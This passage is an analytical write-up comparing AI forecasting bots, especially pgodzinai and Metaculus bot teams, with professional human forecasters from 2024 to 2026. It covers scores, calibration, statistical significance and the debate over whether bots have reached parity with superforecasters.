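Metaculus then compared pgodzinai with the median of the ten Pros on 122 questions, which count as 96 after weighting for related questions. Pgodzinai's head-to-head score was −8.9, with a 95% interval of −18.8 to 1.0. The p-value was 0.079, meaning that if the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Metaculus reported the Pros' lead as not statistically significant because the p-value was above the usual 5% threshold. This was a two-sided test, which allows for either side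 being better. In some later seasons Metaculus used a one-sided test, which checks only whether the Pros were better and would give a p-value of about 0.04 for the 2024 data. The Pros were probably better than pgodzinai, by somewhere between almost nothing and 19 points.

The Pros' median also beat each of the 32 bots that answered more than half of these questions, and the difference was significant for 29 of them. pgodzinai must have been one of the other three.

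### Why the Pros did better

Metaculus checked calibration by sorting each side's forecasts into five groups, from lowest to highest, and comparing the average forecast in each group with the share of questions that resolved Yes. Both sides appeared well calibrated, but the check is coarse because with about 24 questions in a group, chance alone can move that share by up to 20 percentage points.

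The difference was in discrimination, the gap between a forecaster's average forecast on questions that resolved Yes and its average on those that resolved No. This gap was 44 points for the Pros and 26 for pgodzinai, which averaged about 50% on Yes questions and 24% on No questions. The Pros also made more extreme forecasts. Their lowest fifth averaged 2% and their highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for pgodzinai. The bot needed better information to match them. Making its forecasts more extreme wouldn't have helped, because events it called 76% likely happened roughly that often, so raising those forecasts to 87% would have lowered its average score.

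The previous quarter's bots had a problem that was easier to fix. Liptay found that the nine-bot team was biased towards Yes, which a formula can partly correct, though its discrimination was also lower than the Pros', at 21 points to 36. The team had forecast 70% to 75% on its five worst questions, and all five resolved No. pgodzinai's five worst errors were in the opposite direction, perhaps partly because Godzin's prompt included a reminder that most questions resolve No.

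These are the questions on which pgodzinai did worst and best against the Pros:

| Question (late 2024) | pgodzinai | Pros | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami's lowest December temperature never below Anchorage's highest | 12% | 86% | Yes | −196.9 |
| Virginia Beach home prices up at least 4% in a year | 20% | 75% | Yes | −132.2 |
| Trump's net favorability above −4 | 21% | 75% | Yes | −127.3 |
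| Fewer than 275 whooping cough cases in New Zealand in two weeks | 23% | 78.5% | Yes | −122.7 |
| "Hazardous" air in New Delhi for a third of two weeks | 20% | 60% | Yes | −109.9 |
| More than one US dairy recall in December | 20% | 62% | No | 74.4 |
| An Andrea Bocelli concert in New York sells out | 36% | 75% | No | 94.0 |
| Nvidia has the world's largest market value at year's end | 3% | 72% | No | 124.3 |
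| Another Trump cabinet pick drops out | 20% | 80% | No | 138.6 |
| At least 2 million Alabama residents in drought | 37% | 91% | No | 194.6 |

The Nvidia question shows that a single score is weak evidence of skill. The Pros correctly valued the company at $3.6 trillion. pgodzinai put it at $1.2 trillion in its comments, which explains its forecast of a 3% chance that Nvidia would finish first. Nvidia didn't finish first, so the bot's error gained it 124 points. If Nvidia had, the bot would have lost 318 points. If the Pros' 72% was about right, a forecast of 3% would score −194 on average. The opposite outcome on this question, at full weight, would have changed the season's result from −8.9 to about −13.5.

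Metaculus remarked that if pgodzinai's forecasts on its five worst questions had been right, all five would have resolved Yes less than one time in a thousand. The five probabilities do multiply to about 0.0002, assuming the events are independent. But Metaculus picked these questions because pgodzinai had done badly on them. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20% to 25 events, about five of them should happen, even though the chance that five events named in advance would all happen is only 0.0003. The Pros' product is similarly low on the five questions where they did worst against pgodzinai. They had given the actual outcomes 38%, 25%, 28%, 20% and 9%, which multiply to about 0.0005.

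These big misses also explain little of the gap. Ignoring weights, pgodzinai lost a net 63 points on the ten questions in the table, out of a total deficit of about 850. Most of the deficit therefore came from smaller losses on the other questions, as one would expect from a bot with generally poorer information.

### Were the bots "closing the gap"?

Metaculus headlined its 2024 results with the claim that bots were closing the gap, because the bot team's score had risen from −11.3 in the third quarter to −8.9. Readers objected that neither the Pros' lead over pgodzinai nor the improvement was statistically significant. One reader skimmed the summary and concluded that bots were almost as good as the Pros, and saw only on a slower reading that the data didn't show this. Another wanted the summary to give the size of the difference instead of its statistical significance, or to show the discrimination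 plots. A Metaculus employee conceded that the title was "a bit dramatic", but still thought −8.9 was impressive.

The 2.4-point improvement could be due to chance. If the two quarters are independent, its 95% interval is about −12 to 17. The comparison was also between a nine-bot median and a single bot, on different questions. The bots' scores then got worse in each of the next two quarters.

### The Community Prediction

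The evidence on whether pgodzinai beat the Metaculus crowd is contradictory. When Metaculus announced the winners, it said the Community Prediction would have come second in the tournament, and therefore behind pgodzinai. A Metaculus employee later said that the bot team, which consisted only of pgodzinai, had done worse than the Community Prediction, though not significantly.

The two statements can't both be true of the same forecasts on the same questions with the same weights, because whoever wins head to head also gets the higher total peer score. Metaculus may have used different questions for each, or the Community Prediction may have lost ranking points because it didn't cover every question. Neither statement included a score, so it is reasonable to treat the bot and the Community Prediction as roughly level.

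Wilson and Bash made a more direct comparison in the first quarter of 2025, using 27 questions from the Quarterly Cup, a Metaculus tournament open to everyone. The participants' combined forecast beat the bot team's by 4.8 points. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence that the crowd was still ahead.

### The bot team from 2024 to 2026

| Season | Bots on team | Questions | Head-to-head score (95% interval) | pgodzinai on team? |
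|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 9 | 113 | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) | – |
| Q4 2024 | 1 | 96 | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1.0) | Yes |
| Q1 2025 | 10 | 96 | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) | – |
| Q2 2025 | 10 | 93 | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 10 | 99 | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) | Yes |
| Summer 2026 | 10 | – | −0.26 (about −6.6 to 6.0) | – |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer score and a p-value of 0.935. The approximate interval is calculated from that p-value. Dashes mark unknown values.

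The improvement of 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 (interval about 9 to 28) is too large to be chance, unlike the change in 2024. The two teams' forecasts also became much more alike. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of scores on individual questions fell from about 42 points to 18. It isn't clear when the bots caught up, because the bot team did not face the Pros in fall 2025. It also isn't clear how much pgodzinai contributed, because it was one of ten bots in the team's median.

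In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the Pros outscored the bot team on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A team can win most of the questions and still forecast worse overall. For example, if the Pros gave 5% to events that happen 10% of the time, and the bots gave 10%, the Pros would win nine questions out of ten but have the lower average score.

A change in the mix of questions might seem to explain the bots' progress, since multiple-choice questions had been their weakest format and there were fewer of them in 2026. These are the bot team's scores against the Pros by format, with the number of questions:

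| Season | Yes/no | Numeric | Multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −8.7 (20) | −37.5 (24) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −23.2 (21) | −32.9 (17) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 (63) | 3.5 (27) | −5.0 (9) |

The mix of question types helps explain why the gap widened at the start of 2025. Multiple-choice questions made up about a quarter of the questions then and accounted for more than half of the Pros' lead. On yes/no questions alone, the bot team scored −9.8, close to pgodzinai's −8.9 the quarter before. But the mix explains almost none of the later improvement. If the spring 2026 questions had the same mix as those in the second quarter of 2025, the spring scores would average about −1.6 instead of −1.25.

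The rise from pgodzinai's solo score of −8.9 to the bot team's −1.25 in 2026 is partly an effect of averaging several bots' forecasts, since the best single bot in spring 2026 scored only −4.5. The rise is not statistically significant.

The Pros told Metaculus in 2025 that they had also improved, by learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's methods, and that this had helped more than AI tools. The bots may therefore have been improving in early 2025 even as they fell further behind. The Pros' time limit rose from two days per question in the second quarter of 2025 to three in spring 2026, which should have helped them, so it can't explain why their lead shrank.

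About 100 questions a season is too few to determine who forecasts better when the results are this close. Even with the small spread of scores in spring 2026, measuring the gap to within two points either way would take more than 300 questions.

### Individual bots against individual Pros

The Pros look stronger when ranked individually. In the second quarter of 2025, all ten finished above every bot on the shared questions, including pgodzinai. In spring 2026, nine of the ten beat every bot, and the tenth finished behind GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas.

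pgodzinai was not among the top 20 on that joint leaderboard, although it was on the bot team. Metaculus had chosen the team on the other questions. The 20th-placed bot had 1,205 points, so pgodzinai, which answered every question, averaged at most about 12.2. The lowest-placed Pro averaged 18.6. Godzin's bot was clearly not as good as an individual Pro that season, even though a team that included it came close to matching the Pros' team.

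Comparing individual bots with individual Pros is somewhat unfair to the bots, because each Pro's score includes some of the benefit of working with the other Pros. A bot gets that benefit only when Metaculus combines its forecast with those of other bots.

Wilson reports that in summer 2026 only four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and that bots took four of the top ten places. Only the best bots did this well; the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the Pros.

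### Have bots matched the best human forecasters?

Outside the tournaments, people argued for much of 2026 about whether bots could forecast as well as humans. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded that the best bots and the best humans were too close to tell apart, with bots perhaps slightly better in finance and humans slightly better elsewhere. Its evidence included the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, where people and bots competed directly on about fifty questions. Humans came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. The post also describes a bot that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. But trading profits are a poor measure of accuracy because, as the post says, a bot can also make money by being faster than people and by covering hundreds of markets a week.

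The Pros had a clearer lead on Metaculus's FutureEval leaderboard, which rates LLMs running in simple bots and sets GPT-4o at zero. In May 2026 the best LLM was still about 16 points behind them. Metaculus projected, using a straight line, that LLMs would catch up around June 2027. Astral Codex Ten extended the trend to July 2026, added nine months of progress to allow for good scaffolding, and estimated about 31 points for the best bots and 36 for the Pros. The direct contests in spring and summer are better evidence than this extrapolation because they used real scaffolded bots, but they tested those bots in teams of ten.

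The strongest claim of parity came from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). The same was true of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14 to 0.16). A bot called cassi, presumably made by Cassi AI, finished one place above pgodzinai in Metaculus's spring tournament.

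Half of ForecastBench's questions come from time series such as economic data, where an LLM can quickly look up how often something has happened before. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on these market questions too.

The main weakness is that the superforecasters last gave forecasts in 2024. Their current score is a statistical extrapolation, which the Forecasting Research Institute says becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with them for fall 2026. Entrants also see the market price on market questions, so a system can do fairly well by staying close to it. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

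Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejected the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. The company argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does, while superforecasters can decide that the market is overreacting to news. It adds that LLMs had not equalled superforecasters in its own client work, though it calls this a small sample. It also cites the Metaculus Pros' lead "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, which was true of most of the 2024 and 2025 seasons. However, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published on 2 September, reports a near-tie in spring, and the summer result was closer still.

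Some professional forecasters have changed their minds about bots. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote in August that bots were now close to top human performance. A year earlier, he had argued that they could not compete on social and political questions. He works with Preseen, so he also has a commercial interest, but he could point to the summer Metaculus Cup, where bots held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August.

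The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They think that much of the remaining error is unavoidable because the events are partly random, and that good human forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy. The 2026 results fit this prediction, but they also fit the possibility that bots are about to overtake the Pros. Only a clear lead for the bots, on enough questions to rule out luck, would show that Kapoor and Narayanan were wrong.
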